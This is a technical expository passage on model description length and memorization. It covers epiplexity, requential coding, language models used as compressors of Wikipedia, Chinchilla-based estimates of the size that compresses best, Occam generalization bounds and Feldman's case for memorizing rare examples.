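*From Entropy to Epiplexity* defines the model part directly instead of by subtraction. Let X be a random data set, and consider only programs P that can compute the probability of a data set, and draw samples, within a time limit T. Let |P| be the length of the program in bits, and let P* be the program that minimizes

|P| + E[−log₂ P(X)],

with the shorter program winning any tie. The epiplexity is the length |P*|, and the time-bounded entropy is the expected length of the data part under P*. Epiplexity is close to sophistication, but with a limit on computing time and an average over random data sets in place of a single string.

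If the exceptions among the 1,024 labels are new in every draw of the data set, no program can list them in advance. The best program contains the rule and the error rate, so the epiplexity is about 60 bits and the entropy is about 119 bits. If the same 16 exceptions appear in every draw, the program that lists them has a total description length 3 bits shorter. The definition then counts the exceptions as part of the model, but the difference is so small that a change of programming language could reverse it.

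Kolmogorov's definition uses a program that can look back at earlier text, so a fact that appears a thousand times in each data set does not count toward the model. The fact does count if a network with fixed weights replaces the program.

The paper proves that the output of a secure pseudorandom generator, started from a random seed, has almost maximal time-bounded entropy and almost no epiplexity. A program without the seed would have to search for it to assign the right probabilities, and the time limit rules that out. This result concerns random seeds. For one fixed table of digits, a short program could contain both the generator and the seed and print the table quickly. The table would then count as structure, even if nobody could ever find that program.

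To measure epiplexity, one searches over trained networks instead of programs. Training a network with N parameters on D tokens takes about 6ND arithmetic operations, and applying it to a test set of M tokens takes about 2NM. For each computing budget, one looks for the N and D that give the shortest two-part code. One can estimate the model part with a subtraction like the regret, which on a graph is the area between the loss curve and the final loss. Marty and colleagues use the same kind of area to estimate the length of a model.

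This estimate is close to both the regret and the excess description length when a model passes once over a large corpus, because its loss is then nearly the same on text it has trained on and on new text. After many passes over a small corpus, the two losses differ, and subtracting the training loss makes the estimate include memorized exceptions. The paper warns that the difference could matter when a network overfits.

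The experiment also compared rule 30 with rules 15 and 54, and the results differed as intended. Rule 30 gave high entropy and almost no epiplexity. Rule 15 produced data that the models soon predicted well, with low entropy and low epiplexity, and rule 54 gave a good deal of both. These measurements depend on the networks and compute budgets used, and with more computation the estimated epiplexity usually rises as the entropy falls. The paper proves little about how large epiplexity can get, only that if one-way functions exist, some data have epiplexity that grows at least with the logarithm of their length.

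### Memorized bits relative to a reference model

Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, want to know how much a finished model retains about particular training items, without relying on its training history. They compare it with a reference model that stands in for the true distribution of the data. If the trained model gives an item x the probability p(x) and the reference model gives it r(x), the unintended memorization of x is

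max(0, log₂ p(x) − log₂ r(x)).

The memorized bits for an item are those the trained model saves on it compared with a reference model that has learned only the general patterns. For example, a correct answer to a sum shouldn't count as memorized if the reference model can also do the sum.

Measured against the rule and its error rate, the learner that stores the exceptions saves 6 bits on each of the 16 exceptions and about 0.02 bits on each ordinary label. Its unintended memorization is 117.4 bits in total, the same as the regret of the learner that started with the rule. The learner that keeps only the rule has zero unintended memorization. If a learner had to find the rule, its regret also includes the rule's 50 bits, but its unintended memorization does not.

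Morris and colleagues estimate that GPT-style models hold at most about 3.6 bits per parameter. They measured this by training models on random strings, which have no patterns to generalize from.

For a recurring exception, the count depends on the reference model's training text. If that text mentions Canberra often, the reference also gives Canberra a high probability, and the model being measured saves nothing by storing the name. The fact then counts as generalization, even though the model couldn't have inferred it. In their experiments on ordinary text, Morris and colleagues used as references a model of the same size trained on the full data set and an "oracle", the model that compressed the evaluation text best. Both were trained on a much larger collection that included the measured model's training text. A large reference model may therefore have stored some of the same isolated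 errors, and these would also count as zero memorization.

Memorization measured against the oracle first rose as the training set grew, because a small model could learn more about its few training texts than the oracle had. It then fell as the small model began to generalize and did worse on average than the oracle. The formula also uses the better of two models for each item without including the bit needed to specify which one. On text that neither model has seen, the trained model will sometimes do better by chance, so the formula would give a small amount of memorization.

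### Whether any of the bits describe the model

Yang and colleagues state the basic objection to all these subtractions, which is that a prequential code encodes labels and sets aside no bits for the weights. The example partly supports this objection. The learner that stores every label and the learner that keeps only the rule send the same 118.9 bits, so we can't tell from the message which model is more complex.

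The subtraction relies on the symmetry of information, a property of Kolmogorov complexity. Up to small terms, the complexity of the data and the model together equals that of the model plus that of the data given the model. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* gives two reasons why applying this to measured code lengths isn't rigorous. First, a measured code length is only an upper bound on a complexity, and the difference between two upper bounds needn't be a bound on anything. Second, the symmetry doesn't extend to programs with a time limit, so even if a model description of the right length exists, it may take too long to run.

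The subtraction can even give a negative complexity. Suppose we change the storing learner so that it has stored all 1,024 labels but gives each a probability of only 0.75. Anyone who has the network can read off every label by taking the more probable answer, but the labels take 425 bits under its probabilities, so the regret is 118.9 − 425, or about −306 bits. The network holds at least as much about the labels as before the change, but the regret is negative because the final network's probabilities are a poor code for what it has stored.

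The objection is therefore right that the difference is not the length of any message that delivers the model. Qiu and colleagues construct such a message, which they call a requential code. It involves a student model, which the sender wants to transmit, and a teacher model, which only the sender has. At each training step:

1. The student generates a numbered series of candidate batches of training data. The receiver has an identical student and the same random seed, so the receiver can generate the same series.
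2. The sender picks a candidate by a rule that makes the chosen batch look like a random draw from the teacher.
3. The sender transmits the number of that candidate, and both copies of the student train on it.

If the student and teacher agree, almost any candidate will do, and the candidate's number takes very few bits to send. If the teacher expects a label to which the student gives a probability of 1/64, the sender has to try about 64 candidates, and the number takes about 6 bits. In general, each step takes roughly as many bits as the divergence between teacher and student. The receiver gets a trained student without receiving the original training data.

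This code distinguishes the two learners on the 1,024 labels. If the student already has the rule, a teacher that knows only the rule always agrees with the student, so the message contains only a few bits of overhead. A teacher that has stored every label with probability 0.999 differs from the student by 113 bits in total. Sending all the labels as one batch adds overhead, which brings the total to at most about 132 bits under Qiu and colleagues' bound. The exceptions add bits to the message only if the teacher has stored them, and these bits describe the student.

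Qiu and colleagues computed the length of the requential code for models with 100 million parameters trained on 2 billion tokens of text or image data. It was one to two orders of magnitude shorter per token than the prequential code. The prequential code was longer than the model's weights stored at 32 bits each, so it was useless as a description of the model. The subtraction gave a length between the two, but well above the requential code. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* likewise found that the subtraction gave results several times larger than requential coding did, although the two methods ranked data sets in much the same order.

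The requential code describes the student, which only approximates the teacher. The time the sender needs to find a suitable candidate grows exponentially with the divergence, so Qiu and colleagues normally calculate the message's length without sending it. The code also keeps growing throughout training. When they passed repeatedly over the same 100 million tokens, it grew as the model memorized them. It never shrinks when a model forgets, so if the student stored an exception early and lost it later, the 6 bits stay in the count. The regret would not include them, because encoding that label with the final network would again take 6 bits.

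## Language models as compressors, with and without the cost of their weights

Qiu and colleagues' code describes a trained model without its weights, but sending it would take far too long for a large model. A simpler method is to store the weights in a file and add the file's size to the size of the compressed data. Language models suit this method because their loss on a text very nearly equals the size of a compressed file that anyone can produce and decompress.

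### Arithmetic coding

Arithmetic coding represents a text as a single number between 0 and 1. The sender divides the interval from 0 to 1 into one piece for each possible first token, with each piece as wide as the probability the model gives that token. The sender keeps the piece for the actual token, divides it in proportion to the model's probabilities for the second token, and continues to the end of the text. The width of the final interval is the product of the probabilities the model gave to the actual tokens. The message is a binary number inside this interval, and its length is −log₂ of that product, plus at most two bits.

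In the example of 1,024 labels, coding with the rule and its error rate narrows the interval to 63/64 of its width for each label that follows the rule and to 1/64 for each exception. After all the labels, the interval is 2^(−118.9) wide, so 120 bits are enough to identify it.

The receiver runs the same model, finds the piece that contains the number, reads the first token, and uses it to calculate the probabilities for the next token. Both computers have to calculate exactly the same probabilities, because a rounding difference could corrupt every token decoded after it.

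### One gigabyte of Wikipedia

Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues (2023), in *Language Modeling Is Compression*, used this method to compare language models with ordinary compression programs. Their text file, enwik9, is the first billion bytes of a March 2006 copy of the English Wikipedia. They report a raw compression rate, which is the compressed size divided by the original size, and an adjusted rate, which adds the size of the model's weights, stored at 16 bits each, to the compressed size before dividing.

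The table shows both rates as percentages. Delétang and colleagues trained the three small transformers on the first tenth of the same file. Chinchilla and Llama 2 are language models that Google DeepMind and Meta had already trained on large collections of text.

| Compressor | Without weights | With weights |
|---|---|---|
| gzip | 48.1 | 48.1 |
| Transformer, 200,000 parameters | 30.9 | 30.9 |
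| Transformer, 800,000 | 21.7 | 21.9 |
| Transformer, 3.2 million | 17.0 | 17.7 |
| Chinchilla, 1 billion | 11.3 | 211.3 |
| Llama 2, 7 billion | 8.9 | 1,408.9 |
| Chinchilla, 70 billion | 8.3 | 14,008.3 |

Chinchilla 70B, the largest model, compresses the text best but has by far the worst adjusted rate, because its weights take 140 gigabytes, 140 times the size of the file. Using it instead of the 3.2-million-parameter transformer saves 87 megabytes of compressed text.

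The comparison with gzip somewhat favours the language models. Transformers can read only a limited amount of text at once, so Delétang and colleagues cut the file into 2,048-byte pieces and compressed each one separately. Gzip compresses the whole file to 32.3% of its original size, and LZMA2, a stronger program, compresses it to 23.0%. The 3.2-million-parameter transformer still does better than both, even when its weights are counted.

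For a file of this size, each additional million parameters adds 0.2 percentage points to the adjusted rate. Growing the model from 800,000 to 3.2 million parameters adds 0.5 points for the weights and removes 4.7 points from the text, so the adjusted rate falls. Growing it from 3.2 million to a billion removes 5.7 points from the text but adds 199 for the weights. To find the best size, Delétang and colleagues tested small transformers on Wikipedia files of different lengths. For each file, the adjusted rate fell and then rose as the model grew, and longer files had their lowest rate at larger models. They conclude that the amount of data puts a hard limit on the model size that is useful for compression.

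Both rates handle stored exceptions poorly. Chinchilla's training text included Wikipedia, so the model may have stored some of the passages it was compressing. Such storage would improve the raw rate, which leaves out the weights. In the search for the best size, two of the test files were part of the small transformers' training text, so memorized passages could have shortened the compressed text there too. The adjusted rate includes the weights that store these passages, but it adds 16 bits for every weight, whatever the weight is used for.

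Counting the weights makes a large difference for the 1,024 labels. The rule with its error rate compresses them from 1,024 bits to 119, a raw rate of 12%. Storing the exceptions as well brings the raw rate to zero, because that rate leaves out the bits used to store them. With the model part included, both versions have an adjusted rate of about 17%. But a network has to store the list of exceptions in its weights. At 3.6 bits per parameter, the capacity that Morris and colleagues estimated, the 116 bits of the list would occupy about 32 parameters. Those parameters take 514 bits in the 16-bit format, over four times the length of the list, which raises the adjusted rate to 56% even if the rule and the number of exceptions still take only 60 bits.

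The 16-bit format takes more space than necessary, but ordinary compression programs remove little of the excess. When Delétang and colleagues compressed the weights of a 38-million-parameter transformer, gzip reduced them to only 92% of their original size and LZMA2 to 89%.

### Contests that count the decompressor

The Hutter Prize uses the adjusted rate as a contest rule. Marcus Hutter, one of Delétang's co-authors, offers money for compressing the same Wikipedia file. An entry's size is the size of the compression program plus the size of a self-extracting archive. The archive must run within roughly 50 hours on the test machines, using at most 10 gigabytes of memory and no graphics processor (GPU). It also can't use outside data, so a contestant who uses a trained network must include its weights.

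Hutter explains the rule in *Human Knowledge Compression Contest*, the Hutter Prize's page of questions and answers. A program that just stores the file gains nothing, for the same reason as the lookup table of labels. He also considers other ways of counting the model's bits. If each counted as half a bit, the best entry would just store the file. Counting them at half also favors storage in the example of 1,024 labels, where the rule with its list of exceptions scores 88 bits and the rule with an error rate scores 149. When the model's bits count in full, the two scores are about equal.

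On the page, Hutter addresses whether lossless compression wastes effort on spelling mistakes. He replies that a program can reproduce a corrected text and then apply a table of errors, which is again a list of exceptions. He adds that some errors may follow a pattern. For example, typing y for z depends on the keyboard layout, and therefore on the writer's country, which may be related to the subject of the article. A program that found the connection would need fewer bits for those errors.

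As of April 2026, the Hutter Prize's *500'000€ Prize for Compressing Human Knowledge* page gave the record as 110,793,128 bytes, or 11.1% of the file. Kaido Orav and Byron Knoll set it in September 2024 with a program called fx2-cmix. The best transformer in Delétang's table needs 17.7% when its weights are counted. Chinchilla 70B needs only 8.3%, but that figure excludes its weights.

The record may have changed since then. The developer of a newer submission, *cmix-obias*, has published its source code but no total size. The program includes a small pretrained network whose weights take 23,002 bytes, or about 11,500 parameters at 16 bits each. This gives some idea of how few trained weights are worth including under the rules.

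*Large Text Compression Benchmark*, a separate ranking that Mahoney maintains for the same file, also includes the decompressor's size in the total but doesn't limit the hardware. In March 2026, a transformer program called NNCP ranked first with a total of 107,261,318 bytes, of which the decompressor accounted for only 628,955. An earlier version, *NNCP v2*, used networks of 56 million and 187 million parameters, and at 2 bytes per weight the larger one would take 374 megabytes. NNCP avoids storing the weights by using a prequential code, so the archive contains the training program instead, and decompression takes about as long as compression.

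The program *ts_zip* compresses the Wikipedia file to 135.4 million bytes using a language model already trained on English, but this figure excludes the model's 169 million parameters. NNCP, which starts untrained, needs 107.3 million bytes in all. Counting ts_zip's weights at 2 bytes each would bring its total to about 473 million bytes.

A contestant can also send a small part of the network. Tommy He's program tufazip, which Tom's Hardware described in *One gigabyte of Wikipedia losslessly compressed to 105.39MB*, starts with a trained model of 34 million parameters, stored in 4.33 megabytes, or about 1 bit per parameter. The program copies this starter model's two layers to fill a network of 12 layers and 163 million parameters, then trains the network as it works through the text. The total was 105.39 megabytes, compared with 105.98 for a version that began with no trained weights.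 The starter model therefore added 4.3 megabytes to the archive and saved about 4.9 elsewhere in it.

He also tried a larger starter model with six layers. It reduced the compressed text to 99.17 megabytes, but including its weights made the total larger than with no starter model. Even when he didn't send the network's weights, a version with 267 million parameters did slightly worse than one with 188 million. By November 2026, a separate program, cmix-neif 2.0, had reached 89.35 megabytes on Mahoney's benchmark by combining a transformer with hand-built models. Tom's Hardware reports this as a benchmark result, not a prize award.

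### A corpus of 15 trillion tokens

One gigabyte is tiny compared with the text used to train a large language model, so on a realistic corpus a bigger model could save more bits than its extra weights take up. Suppose the sender wants to transmit 15 trillion tokens and stores each weight in 16 bits. The weights then take 16 times the number of parameters, divided by 15 trillion, bits per token. To compare this with the savings, we need to know how much the loss falls as the model grows.

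A common formula for the loss comes from Hoffmann and colleagues, who trained over 400 models in 2022 to find the best balance of model size and data, and then built Chinchilla on the result. For N parameters and D training tokens it is

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β.

E is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and data. The middle term is the loss due to the model's limited size, and the last is the loss due to limited data. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, found that Hoffmann's fitting program had stopped too early. They fitted the formula again and obtained

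L(N, D) = 1.8172 + 482.01/N^0.3478 + 2085.43/D^0.3658,

in nats, the unit of natural logarithms. Only the middle term depends on N. Dividing it by 0.693 gives 0.250 bits per token for a model of 8 billion parameters, 0.118 for 70 billion, and 0.064 for 405 billion.

Going from 8 to 70 billion parameters therefore saves 0.13 bits per token. Storing the 62 billion additional weights takes 62 billion × 16 / 15 trillion = 0.066 bits per token, so the larger model gives the shorter total. Going from 70 to 405 billion saves 0.05 bits per token but adds 0.36 for the weights, about seven times as much.

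The size with the shortest total lies between 8 and 405 billion. Write w for the bits per weight. The total per token is

T(N) = wN/D + (A/ln 2) · N^(−α) + c,

where c contains the terms that don't depend on N. The first term grows with N and the second shrinks, and the total is shortest where one more parameter adds exactly as many bits as it saves. Setting the derivative to zero gives

w/D = (αA/ln 2) · N^(−α−1),

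and solving for N gives

N* = (αAD / (w ln 2))^(1/(1+α)).

With the constants above, αA/ln 2 is 241.9 and D/w is 9.375 × 10^11. Their product is 2.27 × 10^14, and raising it to the power 1/1.3478 gives about 45 billion parameters.

| Parameters | Weights, bits per token | Loss term for size | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 0.009 | 0.250 | 0.259 |
| 45 billion | 0.048 | 0.137 | 0.185 |
| 70 billion | 0.075 | 0.118 | 0.192 |
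| 405 billion | 0.432 | 0.064 | 0.496 |

The remaining terms add about 2.67 bits per token to every row, so these differences are small compared with the whole message. With 45 billion parameters, the message is 5.35 terabytes, of which the weights are 90 gigabytes. With 70 billion it is only a quarter of a percent longer, and with 405 billion it is 11% longer.

The model that compresses the corpus best, counting its weights, has about 335 tokens per parameter. Besiroglu and colleagues put the best ratio for training at about 20, which would pair 15 trillion tokens with roughly 750 billion parameters. Their ratio gives the lowest loss for a fixed amount of computation, without counting the bits needed to send the weights. A developer who follows it will therefore train a model far larger than the one that compresses the corpus best.

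### How far to trust the figure of 45 billion

The refit barely changes the best size. Hoffmann's original constants for the middle term, 406.4 and 0.3392, also give 45 billion, and Besiroglu and colleagues found no statistically significant difference between the two estimates of that term. Their corrections mainly concerned E and the data term, which don't affect the best size here. The exponent α has a standard error of 0.02, and changing it by that amount while holding A fixed moves the best size to 33 or 62 billion. This range probably overstates the uncertainty, because errors in A and α tend to offset each other.

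The range of the data is a bigger worry. Besiroglu and colleagues read 240 points off a chart published in 2022, using the colour of each point to recover its loss to within about 0.01 nats. The models in the original study had between 70 million and about 16 billion parameters and trained on at most 500 billion tokens. Every row of the table except the first therefore extrapolates to larger models, and the corpus is 30 times longer than any in that study. The predicted saving from 70 to 405 billion parameters is only 0.037 nats.

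Later work gives some reason for caution about extrapolating this formula. *Skaling* (2026) compares it with a newer law on several collections of training runs. On one of them, the error in extrapolating to other model sizes was 1.48 for the Chinchilla formula and 0.47 for the newer law. *(Mis)Fitting* (2025), a survey of more than 50 papers, found that differences in training setup and curve fitting can lead to significantly different conclusions. The recommendation about balancing parameters and data is better supported. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) tested the original method under various changes and confirmed the recommendation, but that doesn't establish how much the loss falls at 405 billion parameters.

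The result for the 70-billion model could easily reverse, because its total is so close to the shortest. The conclusion for the 405-billion model is safer, because its saving would have to be almost seven times larger than the formula predicts to cover weights of 16 bits. That required saving is more than the entire 0.118 bits that the formula attributes to the limited size of the 70-billion model.

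### Cheaper weights

Sixteen bits per weight is a convention for running models, and many weights need less precision. The formula for N* contains w only in the ratio D/w, so storing the weights in 4 bits instead of 16 raises N* as much as having four times as much text. If the loss stays the same, the best size rises from 45 billion to about 125 billion parameters. Rounding the weights eventually increases the loss, and the calculation doesn't include that increase.

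At 4 bits per weight, going from 70 to 405 billion parameters adds 0.09 bits per token for the weights, which is still more than the saving of 0.05. The increase and the saving are equal at 2.4 bits per weight. The starter model in tufazip shows that a small network can be useful at about 1 bit per parameter, but it continued to learn after the receiver unpacked it, so it doesn't test a finished model at that precision.

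The count has to include the precision of the parameters, because their number alone means very little. Hutter gives the extreme example of a model with a single real-valued parameter whose digits contain the entire Wikipedia file. A standard statistical penalty that depends on the number of parameters, but not on their digits, would be about 15 bits for this model.

We don't know the shortest code for a given set of weights, so we can only treat the 45 billion as the best size for one way of storing them. A shorter code would increase the best size and make large models look simpler, even though the networks would be the same.

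### Sending the training code

The sender can transmit the training program instead of the weights, as NNCP does. The weights then add nothing to the description length, but the loss on the early text is higher. Delétang and colleagues describe this approach as adding the size of the training script to the log loss. They chose not to use it because training a model during both encoding and decoding takes a lot of compute.

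The Chinchilla formula gives a rough estimate of that extra loss if we treat the fitted loss after t tokens as the loss at position t of one long training run. Averaged over the run, the data term is 1/(1 − β) times its final value, or 0.072 bits per token instead of 0.046. Over 15 trillion tokens, the difference of 0.026 bits per token comes to about 49 gigabytes. The weights of the 405-billion-parameter model take 810 gigabytes at 16 bits each.

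In this formula the terms for size and data are separate, so the extra loss is the same for every N. The largest model would then always give the shortest message, and there would be no best size. In practice large networks do badly on very little data. Besiroglu and colleagues set aside five models trained on fewer than 0.4 tokens per parameter, with losses up to 70% higher than those of models with similar computing budgets. A network of 405 billion parameters would be below 0.4 tokens per parameter for the first 162 billion tokens, about 1% of the corpus. An extra 2 bits per token over that stretch would add 0.02 bits per token to the average, which isn't enough to cancel the advantage over sending the weights. On the much smaller Wikipedia file, He's 267-million-parameter network compressed the file less well than a smaller one.

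Which of the two models compresses better can therefore depend on what the sender transmits. If the sender transmits the weights, the 45-billion-parameter model's message is shorter by 0.31 bits per token. If the sender transmits the training code instead, the 405-billion-parameter model's message is shorter by 0.07 bits per token, not counting any extra loss at the start of training.

### Reusing one model

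If the receiver keeps the model, its weights count only once, however much text it later compresses. Delétang and colleagues note that the model's size becomes negligible if the data are unlimited. The amount of text needed for a larger model to make up for its extra weights depends on how much better it compresses. At 16 bits per weight, the 70-billion-parameter model begins to beat the 8-billion one after about 7.5 trillion tokens, and the 405-billion one overtakes the 70-billion one after about 100 trillion. The essay *Hutter Prize* contains a similar calculation, in which a model that is 1 terabyte larger and saves 0.01 bits per byte breaks even after about 800 terabytes of text.

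The best model size, N*, grows more slowly than the length of the text, D. It is proportional to D^0.742, so the best model for ten times as much text is about 5.5 times larger. The 405-billion-parameter model would be the best choice only for a text of about 290 trillion tokens. As the text grows, the weights take up a smaller share of the message.

Once the size of the weights is negligible, the raw rate and the adjusted rate agree, but running the model still takes computation. Yuan, Shao and Li (2025), in *Information Capacity*, measure compression relative to that computation for 56 open models. They take the number of bits a model saves per token, add a fixed negative offset, and divide by the logarithm of the number of arithmetic operations per token. Models of different sizes in the same series score about the same, partly because the offset was chosen to produce that result. Without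 it, the score falls steadily as the models grow. Because of the logarithm, doubling the computation adds only 1 to the divisor, so this measure penalizes size much less than the adjusted rate does.

When a model is reused and only the new text is encoded, the total description length also leaves out the bits needed to store isolated exceptions. A model that stores a million misprints then has the same data part as one that stores none, provided the misprints don't distort its other predictions.

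### What the saved bits consist of

The saving of 0.13 bits per token between 8 and 70 billion parameters is an average, which very different models could produce. One model could save 0.13 bits on every token because it has learned slightly better rules for grammar and style. Another could save 6.6 bits on one token in 50 and nothing on the rest, because it has stored facts that let it predict tokens like "Canberra", to which the smaller model gives a probability of 1 in 100. Both would have the same loss and compression rate.

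Isolated exceptions probably contribute little to this saving. The formula describes the loss at the end of training. If a model passes over its text only once, that is the loss on text it has not yet trained on, where having memorized a misprint does not help. The saving can include recurring exceptions as well as rules that only the larger model learned. Separating the two requires measuring the loss on individual tokens, as Pan and colleagues did in their synthetic biographies for words that state facts of a known frequency.

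Stored exceptions shorten the message when the finished model encodes its own training text. A model with 405 billion parameters that stored 3.6 bits per parameter, all of it isolated exceptions, could save at most 0.10 bits per token over 15 trillion training tokens. Encoding its weights at 16 bits each would add 0.43 bits per token. Even at 3.6 bits per weight, encoding the weights would take as many bits as the exceptions saved.

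## Generalization bounds, which charge for every stored exception

The code lengths so far measure how briefly a sender can transmit existing data. A generalization bound is a guarantee, calculated from the training data, that a hypothesis's error on new cases stays below some figure. The simplest such bound depends on the length of the hypothesis, so moving an exception from the data part of the code to the model part changes the bound even if the total code length stays the same.

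### The Occam bound

Suppose the n training cases are independent random draws from the same source that will produce the new cases. A hypothesis h predicts a label for every possible input, and |h| is its length in bits under a prefix code that someone fixed before seeing the data. Its training error q is the share of training cases it gets wrong, and its true error p is the probability that it gets a new case wrong. With probability at least 1 − δ, every hypothesis in the code satisfies

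kl(q, p) ≤ (|h| ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / n,

where kl(q, p) = q ln(q/p) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q)/(1 − p)). This is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between two error rates, in natural logarithms. It is zero when p equals q and grows as p moves away from q, so the inequality rules out every true error above a certain value.

If a hypothesis chosen before seeing the data has true error p, its training error is q or lower with probability at most e^(−n·kl(q, p)). But a learner chooses its hypothesis after seeing the data, and among many hypotheses some will fit well by luck. We therefore allow each hypothesis a failure probability of δ · 2^(−|h|). These probabilities add up to at most δ by the Kraft inequality, which limits how many codewords can be short. Setting e^(−n·kl(q, p)) equal to δ · 2^(−|h|) and taking logarithms gives the bound. Each additional bit halves a hypothesis's share of the failure probability,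 so a longer hypothesis needs more evidence for the same guarantee.

### The rule with and without its exceptions

For the 1,024 labels at 95% confidence, δ = 0.05. The rule alone is 50 bits long, so the right-hand side is (34.7 + 3.0)/1,024 = 0.0368. The rule gets 1/64 of the labels wrong, and the largest p that satisfies kl(1/64, p) ≤ 0.0368 is about 7.5%. The error rate adds no bits here, because the bound concerns only which label the hypothesis predicts.

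Storing the exceptions takes more bits here than in the two-part code, where the sender could identify an exception by its place in a list of 1,024 inputs that the receiver already had. A hypothesis in the Occam bound has to label all 1,048,576 possible strings, and its code is fixed before the training list exists, so it can't refer to that list. Naming 16 of the possible strings takes log₂ C(2^20, 16), or about 276 bits, which is 17.2 bits per exception instead of 7.2. The rule and the number of exceptions bring the hypothesis to 336 bits. Its training error is zero, so the bound becomes −ln(1 − p) ≤ 0.230, which guarantees a true error p of at most about 21%.

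| Hypothesis | Model part, bits | Training error | Guaranteed true error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule | 50 | 1.6% | 7.5% |
| Rule and list of exceptions | 336 | 0 | 20.6% |
| Lookup table of the inputs labelled yes | about 6,400 | 0 | 98.7% |

The last row assumes that about half the labels are yes and that the table answers no for all other strings. The error bound in that row is worse than the 50% error of coin tossing, and researchers call such a bound vacuous.

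The first two hypotheses differ on only 16 of the 1,048,576 strings. If every string is equally likely to come next, their true errors differ by at most 0.0015 percentage points, but their guarantees differ by 13 points.

Most of that difference comes from the longer list, but not all of it. Even if the list took only 116 bits, as it did in the two-part code, the hypothesis would have 176 bits and a guarantee of 11.5%. The total code would then be slightly shorter than for the rule with its error rate, and the guarantee would still be looser. The reason becomes clear if we multiply the bound by n/ln 2 and rearrange it in code lengths. For the rule it becomes

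−16 log₂ p − 1,008 log₂(1 − p) ≤ 50 + 118.9 + 4.3.

The right-hand side is the model part plus the data part, plus 4.3 bits for the confidence level. The left-hand side is the number of bits needed to encode the same pattern of hits and misses with a code designed for error rate p. With p at 7.5%, the 16 misses take up 60 of the 173 bits, which leaves 113 for the 1,008 correct labels. If the hypothesis stores the exceptions, the left-hand side has no misses, so all the bits on the right can go toward correct labels and the bound allows a high p. Bits used to encode errors appear on both sides and partly cancel, whereas bits in the model part appear only on the right.

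A better fit does offset some added length in the bound. A 111-bit hypothesis with no training errors would have the same 7.5% guarantee as the rule. The rule can therefore grow by 61 bits to remove its 16 errors, or 3.8 bits per exception, before the guarantee gets worse. In the two-part code, removing an exception from the data part saves about 7.4 bits.

DeMoss and colleagues describe minimizing a bound of this kind as a restatement of the MDL principle. Both do favour short hypotheses that fit well, but they weigh length against fit differently. DeMoss and colleagues use a simpler and weaker form of the bound, in which the true error is at most the training error plus the square root of half the right-hand side. For the 1,024 labels, this form limits the true error to at most 15% for the rule and 34% for the rule with its exceptions.

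The list of exceptions can be shorter if the hypothesis may refer to the unlabelled inputs of both the training and test sets. Yang and colleagues use a bound of this kind by Blum and Langford, which assumes that the training and test cases are drawn together and then split at random. With 1,024 test cases, the exceptions are 16 inputs out of 2,048, so the list takes 132 bits, and the bound on test error is about 18%. Yang and colleagues also derive a bound on test error from the regret, but at 95% confidence their formula multiplies the expected regret by 40.

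### Feldman's argument for storing rare cases

The Occam bound implies that a learner should leave isolated exceptions out of the model. In *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, Feldman (2019) argues from four premises that leaving them out can make accuracy far worse than the best achievable.

1. The data are a mixture of many subgroups, such as species of birds photographed from different angles, and a substantial share of new cases comes from subgroups so rare that a training set of n cases contains about one example of each.
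2. The learner doesn't know how frequent any particular subgroup is.
3. The learner can't predict the label of some subgroups until it has seen an example from them.
4. Fitting one example of a subgroup changes the predictions for the rest of that subgroup.

The first two premises create the difficulty. A case that appears once may come from a subgroup that makes up 1/n of all new cases, or from one so rare that it will never appear again. Storing the case helps only if it comes from the first kind of subgroup, and the learner can't tell from the sample which kind it is.

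In one of Feldman's examples, half the probability belongs to n/2 inputs of frequency 1/n and the other half to n²/2 inputs of frequency 1/n². With n = 1,000, there are 500 inputs that each make up a thousandth of the data and 500,000 that each make up a millionth. About 184 inputs of the first kind and 500 of the second will appear exactly once in a sample of 1,000 cases. If the labels are arbitrary, a learner that stores all 684 can use them to answer 18.4% of new cases correctly, nearly all of them from the 184. A learner that stores none has to guess on these cases and gets half of them wrong, which lowers its accuracy by about 9 points.

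Feldman's theorem gives the loss in general. In the basic version, each subgroup is a single input and the labels have no errors. The expected error of any learning algorithm is then at least

(best achievable error) + τ₁ · (expected number of inputs seen once that the algorithm gets wrong),

where

τ₁ = E[α²(1 − α)^(n−1)] / E[α(1 − α)^(n−1)]

and α is the frequency of a randomly chosen input. An input of frequency α appears exactly once with probability nα(1 − α)^(n−1), so τ₁ is the average frequency of the inputs that the training set contains once. For larger subgroups, Feldman multiplies τ₁ by a number between 0 and 1 that measures how strongly fitting one example affects the predictions for the rest of its subgroup.

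In one example, he draws 50,000 training cases from 50,000 possible inputs whose frequencies follow Zipf's law, so the i-th most common input has a frequency proportional to 1/i. About 17% of the training cases are inputs that appear once, and τ₁ is about 0.47/n. With two labels, the best achievable error is 8.5%, and a learner that guesses on these inputs has an error about 4 points higher. If the frequency distribution has a gap around 1/n, with every input either common or far rarer, τ₁ is close to zero and storing the single cases barely reduces the error.

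The argument covers some mislabelled examples too. When a subgroup has only one example, and its label is more likely to be right than any other, the best policy is to store that label, even though some labels stored this way will be wrong. The loss from not storing it is proportional to how much more likely it is than the alternatives. If a mislabelled example belongs to a subgroup with many others, the others reveal the correct label, and Feldman says that storing the wrong one can do harm.

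### What the tests found

Feldman's theorem assumes a distribution of frequencies that nobody can observe directly. Feldman and Zhang (2020) tested its consequences in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*. They measured the memorization of a training example as the probability that the network labels it correctly when trained on the full training set, minus the probability when it is trained without that example. The average of this difference over the training set essentially equals the generalization gap in classification error.

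Leaving out one example at a time would have required millions of training runs. Instead, they trained 2,000 networks on ImageNet, each on a random 70% of the images, and compared the networks that had seen an image with those that had not. About 32% of the images had a memorization score of at least 0.3. Removing those images lowered test accuracy by about 3.4 points, while removing the same number at random lowered it by 2.6. The difference is modest, but if the memorized images were mostly useless, one would expect removing them to lower accuracy less than removing random images.

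In their second test, they searched for pairs of training and test images in which the network had memorized the training image and its presence raised accuracy on the test image by at least 15 points. ImageNet had 1,641 such pairs, covering 1,462 test images, or 2.92% of the test set. For 1,298 of those test images, only one training image had such an effect. In most pairs, the two images looked alike. On inspection, the highly memorized images were a mixture of unusual examples and wrong labels or outliers, as the theory predicts. On MNIST, where the digits vary little and each class has many examples, memorization played a much smaller role.

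Feldman also points to training methods for protecting private data, which provably limit how much any single case can affect the model. On a data set of house-number photographs, one such method reached 82.7% accuracy, compared with 92.8% for ordinary training. This evidence is less direct because the noise these methods add to training can also interfere with learning the rules.

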